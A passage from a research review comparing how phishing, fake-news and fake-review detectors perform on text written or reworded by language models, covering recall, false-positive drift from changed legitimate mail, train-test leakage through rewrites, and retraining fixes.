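| XGBoost | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

SecureNet's MCC ranged from 0.19 on Claude's text to 0.64 on text from Llama and Ministral. That range is wider than the gap between its overall scores on human-written and model-written mail. PhishingV3 did about equally well on five generators but far worse on DeepSeek. SpamAssassin did worst on Llama, one of the two generators SecureNet handled best. A developer who tested SecureNet only on Llama's text would have concluded that model-written phishing was a modest problem.

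The largest gap in recall was on phishing written by DeepSeek, of which SecureNet caught 7.4% and XGBoost 87.8%. Yet both detectors had an MCC of 0.20 for the same generator, which is possible only if XGBoost made many more mistakes on legitimate mail. If half the test messages were phishing, the published scores imply that XGBoost wrongly flagged about 72% of the legitimate messages and SecureNet almost none.

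That would make XGBoost useless as an email filter. The model may be reacting to machine authorship, since it comes from a study of how to recognise AI-generated phishing by its writing style. SecureNet's low recall on DeepSeek's messages could be partly due to a threshold that is too strict for this generator. A lower threshold might recover some recall without too many false positives, but we can't work out how much from the published scores.

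### Why detectors missed the messages

Chen and colleagues then looked for features of the text that could explain the misses, starting with the persuasion scores mentioned earlier. The scores covered six principles, which the researchers examined in pairs. These included authority, liking and scarcity (the suggestion that time or supply is running out).

In human-written mail, phishing scored higher than legitimate mail on every reported pair, but the differences were modest. For the pair that separated them best, a random phishing message would score higher than a random legitimate one about 65% of the time, ignoring ties. For the weakest pair, it would do so about 55% of the time.

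In model-written mail, most of this difference disappeared. Only two of the 21 pairs still scored higher in phishing, and for those a phishing message would score higher than a legitimate one just 52% of the time. Seven pairs showed no significant difference, and twelve were slightly stronger in legitimate mail. For example, the score for liking combined with liking rose by 0.70 in phishing but by 0.81 in legitimate mail.

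A detector that treats persuasion as a warning sign may therefore flag more innocent messages. The shift affects legitimate messages as well as attacks, so comparing only the attacks would miss part of it.

No single style was harder for every detector to catch. Phishing that scored high on liking, for example, was more likely to get past SecureNet but less likely to get past XGBoost and Rspamd.

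Explicit requests gave a more consistent picture. The researchers took the phishing that SecureNet had caught and compared the messages that PhishingV3 had also caught with those it had missed. They did this for five generators, leaving out DeepSeek because the two groups were too unequal in size. For every generator, the missed messages contained fewer of three kinds of cue:

- Urgent wording was 23 to 41 percentage points less common.
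- References to logins or accounts were 17 to 34 points less common.
- Requests to submit information were 17 to 28 points less common.

A conversational tone made no significant difference for any of the five.

The freely rewritten messages showed a similar pattern. Login and account cues were 36 to 38 points less common in the messages that SecureNet or PhishingV3 missed than in those they caught, requests for information were 32 to 39 points less common, and explicit urgency was about 15 points less common. But the messages SecureNet missed scored higher on scarcity, so they seem to have still pressured the reader while using fewer of the usual phrases.

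These are correlations, since the researchers didn't test whether putting the cues back into missed messages would make the detectors catch them. Generators also differ in how they express a request. Direct instructions to visit a page appeared in 37% of GPT-5.4's phishing messages and 84% of Gemini's, so a detector that depends on one form of request will do better on some generators than on others.

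Other work supports parts of this explanation. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) found that model-written phishing was closer to legitimate email in meaning and wording than older phishing was. In *PEEK* (2024), Chen, Wu and colleagues, several of whom later worked on the survey, selected the 945 model-written phishing emails that differed most from the rest. These emails used more persuasion principles than ordinary phishing but emphasized urgency less. Because of how they were selected, they don't show what typical model-written phishing looks like.

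The findings also help explain why rewriting didn't defeat the filters completely. A model can remove a scam's suspicious phrases, but the message still has to include a request. If a detector has learned only the usual phrases for that request, the model can replace them, but a detector that recognised the request itself would be harder to evade.

### Retraining on rewritten mail

The simplest fix is to add model-written attacks to the training data. Afane and colleagues did this with their three word-frequency classifiers. They used a 5,000-email data set in two versions, one made with GPT-4 and the other with Llama 3, each containing both original and rewritten phishing. When they tested the retrained classifiers on rewritten phishing, the SVM caught 94.4%, up from about 82%. Logistic regression improved by about 11 percentage points and naive Bayes by about 10.

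Retraining on rewritten phishing recovered much of the lost recall, but the test contained only rewritten phishing, so it doesn't show how many legitimate emails these classifiers would flag. This gap is serious because a classifier trained on rewritten phishing and human-written legitimate mail may just learn to recognise the model's style. Rewriting some of the legitimate mail as well would remove this shortcut.

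The paper also doesn't make clear which model wrote the test emails. They may have come from a generator whose emails were also in the training data, in which case the test can't show that retraining works against a new generator. SecureNet's scores varied so much between generators that a retrained classifier could easily do well on GPT-4's phishing and badly on DeepSeek's.

PEEK, the earlier project, tried to produce better training data. It trained a small version of Llama 3.1 on older phishing emails, alongside a second network that learned to distinguish the generated emails from real ones. ChatGPT then checked the output and accepted 84.8% as realistic phishing, compared with 21.4% of the output from Llama without this training. Chen and colleagues retrained three phishing detectors on the accepted emails and compared the results with retraining on two existing sets of generated phishing.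 The table shows accuracy from one set of runs.

| Detector | Before retraining | Retrained on IWSPA 2023 | Retrained on DeepAI | Retrained on PEEK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQ | 32% | 63% | 55% | 90% |
| ALBERT | 54% | 59% | 58% | 88% |
| RoBERTa | 54% | 83% | 58% | 91% |

Training on PEEK's emails improved the detectors far more than training on the other two sets, so the quality of generated training data matters. But the paper's tables describe the test mail as existing phishing and benign emails, so the gains appear to be on older, human-written attacks. Because the detectors performed about as well as guessing, or worse, before retraining, part of the improvement may also have come from adapting them to a new collection of emails.

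The project also tested the detectors against four programs that make small changes to words or characters. Retraining on PEEK usually helped. Against one program, the share of attacks that got past RoBERTa fell from 44% to 20%. ALBERT did less well against another, where the share fell from 85% to 65%. None of the four rewrites a whole message, as a language model can.

Three other detectors in the project were instead used to distinguish PEEK's phishing from older phishing, and they reached 99% accuracy after retraining. This shows how easily a classifier can learn the style of one known generator, which is a reason to doubt any retraining result obtained without legitimate mail from the same generator. The paper reports no test on phishing from a generator absent from the training data.

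Small test sets are another problem. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) reports that cleaning the text before classification helps detectors catch phishing from ChatGPT and Llama. But the researchers generated about 300 emails and kept only the 88 they found convincing, 43 from ChatGPT and 45 from Llama. One more missed email from either model would lower a detector's recall on that model's emails by more than two percentage points.

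### Looking for intent and the requested action

Chen and colleagues recommend a different fix, which is to model the sender's goal and what the sender asks the reader to do. This is sensible given their results, because rewriting changed the wording of phishing requests more than the requests themselves. They didn't build or test such a detector in the benchmark.

The survey describes a study in which Nahmias and colleagues asked language models whether each email showed signs of social engineering, then trained a classifier on the answers. They trained it only on older phishing and legitimate mail, which differed a lot in style from model-written phishing. According to the survey, the signs were still useful on new phishing. The training data contained no model-written phishing, so every generator was new to the classifier, which makes this a stronger test than either of the retraining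 experiments. But the study covers only one detector, and success on one sort of targeted phishing wouldn't guarantee success on the six generators in the benchmark.

Language models that judge emails without special training also meet this condition, at least in principle. In the E-PhishGEN test, nobody had trained them on the new emails, and most did much better than the older detectors. Only one of the 14, GPT-4o-mini, had written the emails. However, *LLM-Powered Intent-Based Categorization of Phishing Emails* (2025) tested several language models on recognising phishing intent and found mixed results, so an operator can't assume that a model capable of writing phishing will also be good at spotting it.

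Training a smaller detector to recognise requests would require emails labelled by the action they request, and such labels are scarce. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) describes a study that sorted 503 phishing emails by hand according to requested actions such as clicking, downloading, replying and calling, but notes that it offered no automatic way to label larger collections.

The action a message requests is also weak evidence of fraud when legitimate senders ask for the same thing. A real bank sometimes asks customers to log in, and a real supplier sometimes sends new payment details. To tell these messages from fraud, a filter also needs reliable evidence of the sender's identity, which none of these text-only tests supplied.

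The six generators in the benchmark would allow a much better test of retraining. Researchers could train a detector on phishing from five of them and test it on the sixth, repeating this for each generator. If they set the threshold on legitimate mail written by both people and models, they could also see whether the detector had learned to recognise fraud or only a machine's style.

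## An experiment that separates changed attacks from changed legitimate mail

A filter can do badly on new mail because the attacks have changed or because the legitimate mail has. In several tests of model-written phishing, both changed at once. Hakim and colleagues tested the two changes separately. When the legitimate mail came from the same source as in training, most of their detectors caught as much phishing after language models reworded it as they had before. When the legitimate mail came from a newer source, ordinary trained classifiers raised about twenty times as many false alarms as the researchers had allowed.

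### The emails and the detectors

Both experiments used DataPhish 2025. *Constructing and Benchmarking* (Tóth, Bisztray and Dubniczky, 2025) describes the dataset as work and personal mail, with some additions from older public collections. It has 3,075 original emails: 1,125 phishing, 1,000 spam and 950 legitimate. Each email, including the legitimate ones, also has three reworded versions, one by a DeepSeek model, one by an OpenAI model and one by a model from a mixed group that included Gemini, Llama and Grok. Tóth and colleagues told the models to preserve the meaning, intent and emotional tone, and to leave every link, name, date and number unchanged.

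Hakim and colleagues left out the spam and compared five detectors:

- *Word regression* is logistic regression on word frequencies.
- *Embedding regression* is the same method applied to embeddings.
- *Two-sided matching* uses embeddings to find the phishing and legitimate training emails most similar to a new message, and subtracts the legitimate similarity from the phishing similarity.
- *Phishing-only word matching* scores a message by how closely its words match those of known phishing.
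- *CyberCane*, the researchers' own detector, matches embeddings to known phishing and adds points for warning signs such as a shortened link or a request for a password.

The two regressions and two-sided matching learn from legitimate mail as well as phishing. Phishing-only word matching and CyberCane use legitimate mail only to set the threshold. For every detector, the researchers chose the threshold that flagged 1% of a sample of legitimate mail from the training source. They repeated the experiments with five different splits of the data and averaged the results.

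### When only the phishing changed

The researchers trained the detectors on human-written DataPhish emails and tested them on model-written versions of other emails. As a control, they also tested them on human-written emails.

| Detector | Recall, human-written | Recall, model-written | False positives, human-written test | False positives, model-written test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word regression | 89.8% | 91.7% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
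| Embedding regression | 91.6% | 92.6% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Two-sided matching | 92.5% | 93.4% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Phishing-only word matching | 44.0% | 27.2% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| CyberCane | 87.6% | 87.7% | 1.1% | 0.9% |

Recall changed by less than two percentage points for four of the five detectors. Phishing-only word matching lost more than a third of its recall because it catches an email only when a known phishing email uses much the same words. The rewrites kept every link, and the detectors could read the web addresses, so some useful evidence was bound to survive.

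The false-positive rates were close to 1% in both tests but differed slightly, so the classifier, the threshold or the legitimate messages must have changed between them. The model-written test may have used a different sample of legitimate messages, or included reworded versions.

The researchers had set a criterion in advance for showing that CyberCane kept closer to its false-positive budget than the regressions did. CyberCane failed it because no detector went far over budget. It also caught four to six percentage points less phishing than the detectors trained on both kinds of mail.

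Tóth and colleagues had found similar stability with a language model as the detector. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without special training, to sort the emails into phishing, spam and legitimate mail. Its accuracy was 66.9% on the originals and between 66.3% and 67.0% on the three sets of rewrites. Its F1 for phishing was 0.93 or 0.94 throughout. The low overall accuracy was mostly due to spam that Claude took for legitimate mail. (The paper blames confusion between phishing and spam, but merging those two categories raised accuracy by less than three points.)

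### When the legitimate mail changed

In the other experiment, Hakim and colleagues trained the detectors and set their thresholds on old public mail, using phishing from the Nazario collection and legitimate mail that SpamAssassin's developers had published in 2002. They then tested the detectors on DataPhish. The last two columns of the table apply the measured rates to an organisation that receives 10,000 messages a day, 100 of them phishing.

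| Detector | False-positive rate | Recall | False alarms per day | Phishing missed per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word regression | 22.9% | 98.2% | 2,267 | 2 |
| Embedding regression | 20.2% | 99.7% | 2,000 | 0 |
| Two-sided matching | 22.5% | 100.0% | 2,228 | 0 |
| Phishing-only word matching | 4.5% | 79.8% | 446 | 20 |
| CyberCane | 5.4% | 86.4% | 535 | 14 |

A 1% false-positive rate would have meant 99 false alarms a day. With embedding regression, staff would have to check about 2,100 flagged messages to find 100 phishing emails.

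An ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. On held-out mail from the old collections, the three detectors trained on both kinds of mail caught 99.9% of the phishing, with false-positive rates of 0.9% to 1.2%. Even when the researchers set the thresholds so high that no legitimate message in the old sample crossed them, those detectors still flagged 9% to 14% of the legitimate mail in DataPhish.

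The exact rates are uncertain because the legitimate test messages were versions of only about 190 originals. For embedding regression, the 95% confidence interval runs from 14.8% to 26.3%, which is still far above 1%.

The experiment doesn't show why the newer mail caused the false alarms. That mail was more recent than the training mail and came from different people, and language models had reworded three-quarters of it. But Hakim and colleagues also found false-alarm rates far above the intended limit without any model-written text. They kept the phishing the same and moved the detectors among three older collections of legitimate mail: SpamAssassin's, one from a 2008 spam-filtering competition called CEAS, and the linguists' mailing list that Androutsopoulos and colleagues had used in 2000. In four of the six combinations, even the better of the two regressions flagged between 7.6% and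 58.4% of legitimate messages. A change in the source of legitimate mail is therefore enough to make a threshold fail. Comparing human-written and reworded versions of the same legitimate emails would show whether machine rewording raises the false-alarm rate further.

The range of legitimate mail used in training seems to matter a lot. Detectors trained on the linguists' list did worst, and the two regressions flagged 72% and 94% of DataPhish's legitimate mail. When trained on the more varied CEAS mail, the regressions flagged 9% and 11%, and they stayed within budget on the other two old collections. Detectors trained on DataPhish and tested on older mail also stayed within budget on average.

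### Why the ranking survived and the threshold did not

A detector can still give phishing higher scores than legitimate mail after its threshold has stopped working. Suppose the scores for each kind of mail follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the average score is 0 for old legitimate mail, 1.5 for new legitimate mail, and 4.5 for phishing. These numbers are invented, but they give results close to the measured ones.

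| | Old legitimate mail | New legitimate mail |
|---|---|---|
| Share above the old threshold of 2.33 | 1% | 20% |
| Chance that a random phishing email scores higher than a random legitimate one | 99.9% | 98.3% |
| Threshold needed for a 1% false-positive rate | 2.33 | 3.83 |
| Recall at that threshold | 98.5% | 75% |

The new legitimate mail still scores well below most phishing, so the ranking is nearly as good as before. But a fifth of it scores above the old threshold, because that threshold marks the top 1% of a different set of scores.

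The naive Bayes formula suggests why legitimate scores would rise. A filter trained on the linguists' list learns that words about linguistics point strongly to legitimate mail. An ordinary office email contains few of those words, so little offsets its "account" and "password", and its score rises. The regressions probably fail for a similar reason, since they also give negative weights to whatever was typical of the old legitimate mail.

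In the actual experiment, a random phishing email scored higher than a random legitimate one 97.7% of the time with word regression, 98.4% with embedding regression and 98.9% with two-sided matching. The researchers then used the DataPhish labels to find the thresholds that would have given a 1% false-positive rate. At those thresholds, the three detectors would have caught 66% to 74% of the phishing. Their near-perfect recall in the previous table therefore depended on thresholds far too low for the new mail.

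The ranking was only partly preserved. When the researchers trained the same three methods on DataPhish itself, they caught 86% to 94% of phishing, with false-positive rates of 0.8% to 1.6%. The two tests used somewhat different phishing emails, but a gap that large suggests that old training data also makes the most difficult messages harder to separate.

### Scoring by resemblance to known phishing

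CyberCane gives a new legitimate message a high score only if it resembles known phishing or triggers one of the fixed rules. The score doesn't depend on old legitimate mail, so an unfamiliar message about payroll or a software update isn't penalized just for being unlike earlier mail.

The false-positive rate was 20% to 23% for both regressions and about 5% for both phishing-only methods, so leaving legitimate mail out of the score reduced false positives about fourfold. Replacing word frequencies with embeddings made little difference to false positives and mainly improved recall. At the strictest threshold, which no legitimate message in the old sample had crossed, CyberCane caught 77.3% of the phishing and phishing-only word matching caught 25.8%.

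At the 1% budget, CyberCane missed 14 of every 100 phishing emails, while embedding regression missed almost none. Much of that gap comes from their different false-positive rates. With thresholds that gave exactly 1% false positives on DataPhish, CyberCane would have caught 73.2% of phishing emails, about the same as two-sided matching and more than either regression. Its advantage was mostly that its false-positive rate stayed closer to the intended 1%, though it still produced more than five times the intended number of false alarms. When the threshold was set on the linguists' list, CyberCane flagged 26.9% of legitimate mail, so setting its threshold still requires a representative sample.

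A detector that looks for resemblance to known phishing will also miss attacks that resemble none of it. When the researchers used CyberCane to catch spam as well as phishing, its recall was 14.6%. Adding as many as 50 labelled examples of newer phishing to its index raised recall by less than one percentage point.

Innocent text can also dilute the resemblance, as in the good-word attacks that Lowd and Meek studied. Adding an equal amount of legitimate text to each phishing email cut CyberCane's recall from 86.4% to 51.7%. A revised version that scores parts of an email separately and uses the most suspicious part caught 71.7% of the padded phishing. On ordinary mail, it had a false-positive rate of 2.7% and a recall of 82.0%.

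Another way to avoid depending on old legitimate mail is to have a large language model judge each email without being trained for the task. Llama 3.3 70B caught 83.7% of the DataPhish phishing and flagged only 0.2% of the legitimate mail, better than any of the five detectors. It took 4.6 seconds per email, compared with 0.2 seconds for CyberCane running locally, and cost about $64 per million emails. The organisation also has to send the model the text of every email, with personal details removed, and a hospital may not accept that. The choice of model matters, since gpt-oss-120b caught only 56.4% of the phishing and flagged 0.7% of the legitimate mail.

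### Repairing the threshold

The most direct fix is to set the threshold on a sample of the organisation's own legitimate mail. Operators use public collections because privacy rules often make such a sample hard to collect and label.

To avoid needing labels, Hakim and colleagues collected scores for unlabelled DataPhish mail, assumed that the scores formed a low group and a high group, and treated the low group as legitimate. This reduced the false-positive rates of the detectors that learned from both kinds of mail, but mostly left them between 5% and 10%. CyberCane's false-positive rate fell to 0.3%, but its recall fell to 62%. On the older collections, the method worked about as well for the other detectors as for CyberCane, so it may be worth trying with any detector. The researchers' main advice is to measure the false-positive rate on an organisation's own mail before relying on a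 threshold.

A small labelled sample may be enough. In *Cross-model evaluation of phishing detectors against LLM-generated emails*, Gutierrez, Villegas-Ch and Govea (2026) found a similar threshold problem in a different task, distinguishing human-written from model-written phishing. They used 5,000 human-written emails and 4,986 from GPT-4.1, DeepSeek 3.2 and Llama 3.3. They trained each classifier to recognise one model's phishing from 17 measures of writing style, then tested it on another model's.

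F1 fell by 28 percentage points when the model writing the emails changed. But the classifiers still ranked the emails well, scoring a random model-written email higher than a random human-written one more than 96% of the time. Resetting the threshold using a small labelled sample from the new model cut the loss to 4 points. Training on phishing from all three models together raised F1 to 0.997 on each, but this didn't test the classifiers on an unfamiliar model. None of the emails were legitimate, so Gutierrez and colleagues measured how well a threshold carries over from one model to another, not how well a filter separates phishing from ordinary mail.

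### When a rewrite ends up in the training data

In an earlier version of their study, Hakim and colleagues divided DataPhish at random into training and test messages. This split was flawed because each email has three close variants in the collection. If a random 70% of the messages go into training, the chance that they include at least one of the three is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%. The researchers found that 2,211 of the 2,300 test messages (96%) had another version of the same email in the training data.

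A detector that looks for similar emails can then match a test email to its sibling without having learned anything about phishing in general. An earlier version of the detector caught 99.7% of phishing emails that had a sibling in training and 82.1% of those that didn't. The second figure is imprecise because only 89 test messages had no sibling, but the overall recall of 99.1% clearly overstated the detector's performance.

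In the newer experiments, the researchers kept all versions of an email, and any near-duplicates, on the same side of the split. This sorted the 12,300 messages into 2,699 independent groups.

They also found overlap between collections that were supposed to be separate. About 602 of the 900 phishing messages in each DataPhish test set belonged to families in which at least one version nearly duplicated an email in the older training data. The researchers removed these before testing detectors trained on old mail, which left about 300 phishing messages from roughly 75 originals. Hakim and colleagues date the Nazario emails to 2004–2007, so the overlap also means that much of the phishing in a collection named for 2025 is probably old.

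Published accuracy on any collection that contains rewrites is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers kept each original and its rewrites together in either the training set or the test set. The improvement that Afane and colleagues obtained by retraining may have the same problem, because their training data mixed original and rewritten phishing. If that data included other versions of the test emails, part of the gain came from the classifier recognising them.

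Older results have a related weakness. Pajola and colleagues examined 100 papers on phishing detection and found that most relied on some of the same eight collections. Several papers reported accuracies above 98%, but few released their code, so outsiders can't easily check how the researchers split their data into training and test sets. Even a clean split tests a detector only on more mail from the same source. Hakim and colleagues' detectors also looked nearly perfect on that kind of test.

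### Why other experiments found large drops

The trained detectors' steady recall seems to contradict most earlier results on model-written email, but the experiments differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement.

| Experiment | Trained on mail from the test collection? | Legitimate mail in the test | How the models produced the attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hakim and colleagues, changed phishing | yes | same source as in training | neutral rewording | recall steady for four of five detectors |
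| Tóth and colleagues | no | reworded as well | neutral rewording | accuracy steady |
| Afane and colleagues, word-frequency classifiers | yes | unchanged | rewording meant to get past filters | naive Bayes recall fell from 94% to 70% |
| Chen and colleagues, overall comparison | no | from different data sets | many methods | MCC fell for nine of ten detectors |
| Pajola and colleagues | no | newly written by a model | newly written | F1 fell from 0.94 or more to 0.75 or less |

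Chen and colleagues compared emails from different data sets and ran their ten detectors as released, with thresholds set on other mail. Any of the detectors could therefore have had the threshold problem that Hakim and colleagues measured.

The main measure in that benchmark, MCC, can fall sharply even if the detector catches just as many attacks. If one message in ten were phishing, embedding regression's results on the old collections, with 99.9% recall and 1.2% false positives, would give an MCC of 0.94. Its results on DataPhish, with 99.7% recall and 20.2% false positives, would give 0.53. Someone who saw only those two scores might conclude that model-written phishing was evading the detector, when almost all of the drop came from the detector flagging legitimate mail.

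But false positives don't explain everything. In Chen and colleagues' more controlled tests, the rewriting method and the choice of language model also changed how much phishing the detectors caught. Rewording clearly can reduce recall for a detector trained on other mail, and it did so for phishing-only word matching even within DataPhish.

The results of Afane and colleagues are the hardest to reconcile with those of Hakim and colleagues, because their word-frequency classifiers were trained on the same collections and still missed more phishing after rewriting. The most likely reason is that the emails were rewritten for different purposes. Afane and colleagues asked GPT-4o for versions that would evade phishing detectors and had it remove several common warning signs. The DataPhish models had to preserve the emotional tone, so an urgent email stayed urgent.

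The same difference may explain why Claude's accuracy held steady on DataPhish while GPT-4o and Gemini missed more of the phishing that Afane and colleagues rewrote. *Phishing Detection in the Gen-AI Era* (2025) also reports that every model it tested did noticeably worse after rephrasing, though detectors based on language models held up comparatively well.

Neutral rewording is a reasonable approximation of what attackers do when they use a model to improve their English, which Barracuda believes is their main use of models. It is a much weaker test of how a classifier would perform against a determined attacker, because the DataPhish models reworded each email without any feedback from a detector. Apart from the padding test, Hakim and colleagues haven't measured how CyberCane performs against attacks designed to defeat it. Word regression's 91.7% recall therefore doesn't estimate the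 share of attacks it would catch from someone who keeps rewriting an email until it gets through.

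## Fake reviews, false news and hate speech

A mail provider can check the sender's domain even when an email's wording shows no sign of abuse, but classifiers for false news, fake reviews and hate speech often have only the text. Researchers have found that some of these classifiers miss abuse after a language model has reworded it, and that others flag harmless text because a model wrote it.

### True news flagged because a model wrote it

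In *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) took true and fake articles from two public collections, GossipCop (celebrity gossip) and PolitiFact (politics). They had ChatGPT write a new fake article from the title and description of each human-written fake. They then trained ten detectors, all small neural language models such as BERT and RoBERTa, on human-written true news and both kinds of fake. They also tested the detectors on true articles that ChatGPT had paraphrased. The table shows the range across the ten detectors on gossip articles.

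| Kind of article | Share flagged as fake |
|---|---|
| Fake, model-written | 98–99.9% |
| Fake, human-written | 56–78% |
| True, paraphrased by ChatGPT | 42–76% |
| True, human-written | 7–20% |

The detectors caught nearly every model-written fake but missed many human-written ones. They also flagged true stories as fake far more often after ChatGPT had paraphrased them. For the larger version of RoBERTa, the false-positive rate rose from 19% to 76%.

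This is mostly because every model-written article in the training data was fake, so a detector could classify an article as fake from its machine wording alone. But the detectors also learned other cues. RoBERTa caught 99.9% of the model-written fakes but flagged the paraphrased true stories less often, which it would not have done if it had relied on authorship alone.

The fix was to add ChatGPT's paraphrases of true news to the training data. RoBERTa then flagged only 9% of the paraphrased true stories as fake and caught 84% of human-written fakes, up from 78%. All ten detectors improved on both kinds of gossip article, perhaps because they could no longer rely on machine wording to identify fakes. The before-and-after comparison covers only these two kinds, so it doesn't show whether the detectors got worse on ordinary true news.

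Su, Cardie and Nakov then varied the training mix in *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models* (2023). The table shows how many model-written fakes RoBERTa caught under four of the mixes.

| True news in training | Fake news in training | Model-written fakes caught |
|---|---|---|
| All human-written | One-third model-written | about 99% |
| Half model-written | All human-written | 20% |
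| All model-written | All human-written | 4% |
| All model-written | One-third model-written | 98% |

The same detector can catch almost all model-written fakes or almost none, depending on which class of training articles contained model-written text. When all the training articles were human-written, RoBERTa caught model-written fakes about as well as human-written ones. Su, Cardie and Nakov therefore recommend training only on human-written news if the detector will be used on the same kind of news.

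When the RoBERTa detector trained on human-written gossip was tested on political news, its accuracy fell by 52 percentage points on human-written true articles and by 7 points on model-written fakes. The political test had only 97 articles of each kind, but the 52-point drop is too large to be chance. As with the email detectors that Hakim and colleagues tested on newer mail, unfamiliar legitimate text reduced accuracy more than model-written attacks did. Training on a mix of all four kinds of article reduced the drop on human-written true articles only slightly, to 44 points.

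### Fakes disguised as CNN, and true news disguised as a tabloid

In *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023) had GPT-3.5 rewrite fake articles in the style of CNN and true articles in the style of the National Enquirer, an American tabloid. All 13 detectors performed worse on the rewritten articles. RoBERTa's F1, averaged over the true and fake classes, fell from 74% to 71% on GossipCop, from 87% to 76% on PolitiFact, and from 82% to 52% on Labeled Unreliable News (LUN). The largest drop was 38 points, for Llama 2, which classified the LUN articles without any training for the task.

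The original researchers disguised both the fake and the true news in the test that produced the 38-point drop, but later papers, including *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (Singh, Goyal and Sharma, 2026), describe the drop as the effect of disguising fake news. The researchers' other test sets show that disguising the true news mattered a great deal. In one of these sets, the fakes still imitated CNN, but the true articles imitated The Sun, a British tabloid, instead of the National Enquirer.

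| Fakes imitate | True news imitates | RoBERTa's F1 on LUN | Llama 2's F1 on LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | National Enquirer | 52% | 33% |
| New York Times | National Enquirer | 54% | 33% |
| CNN | The Sun | 68% | 51% |
| New York Times | The Sun | 69% | 51% |

Changing the tabloid that the true articles imitated raised F1 by 16 to 18 points, while changing the newspaper that the fakes imitated made almost no difference. False alarms on true news therefore probably account for about half of the drop on LUN, or more, and a publisher of false news can't cause them by disguising its own articles.

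Singh and colleagues asked three open language models, from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral families, whether each article in the same test sets was real or fake. Averaged over the four disguises, accuracy fell to between 56% and 69% of its original level. Under the most damaging disguise, accuracy was 31–41%, worse than guessing, and the models' confidence in their wrong answers stayed high. Llama 3 got about 37% of the LUN articles right when true news imitated the National Enquirer and about 59% when it imitated The Sun. Because half the articles were true, Llama 3 misclassified roughly 44 more of every 100 true articles in the Enquirer style than in the Sun style.

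In a separate test, Singh and colleagues compared accuracy on original articles with accuracy on versions rewritten in four tones, applying each tone to both true and fake news. Neutral and objective rewrites did little harm. Sensational and emotional rewrites cut accuracy to between 58% and 83% of its original level, plausibly because the alarmist tone made every article look fake. The researchers caution that such odd text might make these models worse at any task. The models are also small and much older than the study, so the results may not apply to the strongest current models.

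### How one habit produces both errors

A hypothetical detector that scores only style can reproduce both sets of results. Suppose its training data contains equal numbers of fake and true articles, and 60% of the fake ones and 15% of the true ones are sensational. Under naive Bayes, a sensational tone adds 1.4 to an article's score and a sober tone subtracts 0.8. The detector flags every article that scores above zero.

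Suppose the developer adds model-written fakes to the training data until models have written half of the fakes but only 1% of the true articles. Machine wording then raises the log-odds that an article is fake by 3.9, and human wording lowers them by 0.7.

| Article | Score after training on human-written news | Score after adding model-written fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written, sensational | 1.4 (flagged) | 0.7 (flagged) |
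| Human-written, sober | −0.8 (passed) | −1.4 (passed) |
| Model-written, sensational | 1.4 (flagged) | 5.3 (flagged) |
| Model-written, sober | −0.8 (passed) | 3.2 (flagged) |

None of these scores depends on whether the article is true. After the first kind of training, the detector passes fakes that a model has rewritten in a sober style and flags true stories that a model has rewritten in a tabloid style, as Wu and colleagues found. After the second kind, it flags everything a model wrote and passes sober fakes written by people, which is close to what Su and colleagues found. If models had written half of the true articles and 1% of the fakes in the training data, machine wording would subtract 3.9 from the score, and the detector would pass nearly all model-written fakes.

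How much a detector should rely on style depends on what the labels mean. GossipCop and PolitiFact label stories by whether they are false, while LUN labels articles by whether they are reliable. LUN's unreliable class has equal numbers of satirical articles, hoaxes and propaganda pieces. Satire has a recognisable style, so a detector can do well on LUN without distinguishing true claims from false ones. This may be why restyling reduced detectors' performance most on LUN.

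Style is a weak clue to whether news is false. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) cites earlier research in which measures of style separated extremely partisan news from mainstream news with an F1 of 0.78 but reached only 0.46 at identifying fake news. Schuster and colleagues found that a detector did little better than guessing when a few reversed statements were the only sign of falsehood. Readers also have trouble judging authorship. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 participants could not reliably tell model-written news from human-written news for any of six models.

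Wu and colleagues tried to remove style from the verdict. Their detector, SheepDog, trains on each article together with two rewrites by a language model, one sober and one sensational. The training loss has three parts:

loss = L(style) + L(news) + L(reasons)

L(news) penalises wrong verdicts on the original article. L(style) penalises any difference between the verdict on the original and the verdicts on its two rewrites, which discourages the detector from relying on tone. L(reasons) rewards the detector for also predicting the reasons a language model gave for an article being fake, such as a lack of credible sources.

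On the disguised LUN articles, SheepDog's F1 was 86%, compared with 52% for RoBERTa, the model it builds on. Almost all of that gain came from the rewrites, since F1 fell to 53% without them but only to 85% without the reasons. SheepDog also did better on the original LUN articles, with 93% compared with 82%, so ignoring tone didn't lower its F1 on ordinary text.

GPT-3.5 had written both the training rewrites and the disguised test articles, which could have made the test too easy. But when Llama 2 wrote the training rewrites instead, F1 on the disguised LUN articles was still 82%. This is better evidence of a lasting fix than the phishing retraining experiments, because the detector had not trained on text from the model that wrote the test articles. On GossipCop, which covers celebrity news, SheepDog's F1 was only about 75% with or without the disguise, so a detector that no longer reacts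 to style can still fail to tell whether a story is true.

### Reviews that nobody could tell apart

A review's wording contains even less evidence of whether the review is genuine. Britain's Department for Business and Trade defined a fake review as one that doesn't reflect a real experience of the product and is designed to mislead. A seller's friend can write a fake review by hand, and an honest customer can ask a chatbot to tidy up a real complaint.

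In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) tested whether people and language models could spot model-written reviews. They took 25 reviews of home and kitchen products from Amazon and had OpenAI's o1 write 25 more, imitating the length, tone and typing errors of real ones. They showed all 50 reviews to 288 people in Britain and gave each review three times to each of seven leading language models. The table counts a "fake" verdict as a flag.

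| Judges | Model-written reviews flagged | Human-written reviews flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 288 people | 36% | 34% |
| Seven language models, on average | 9% | 17% |

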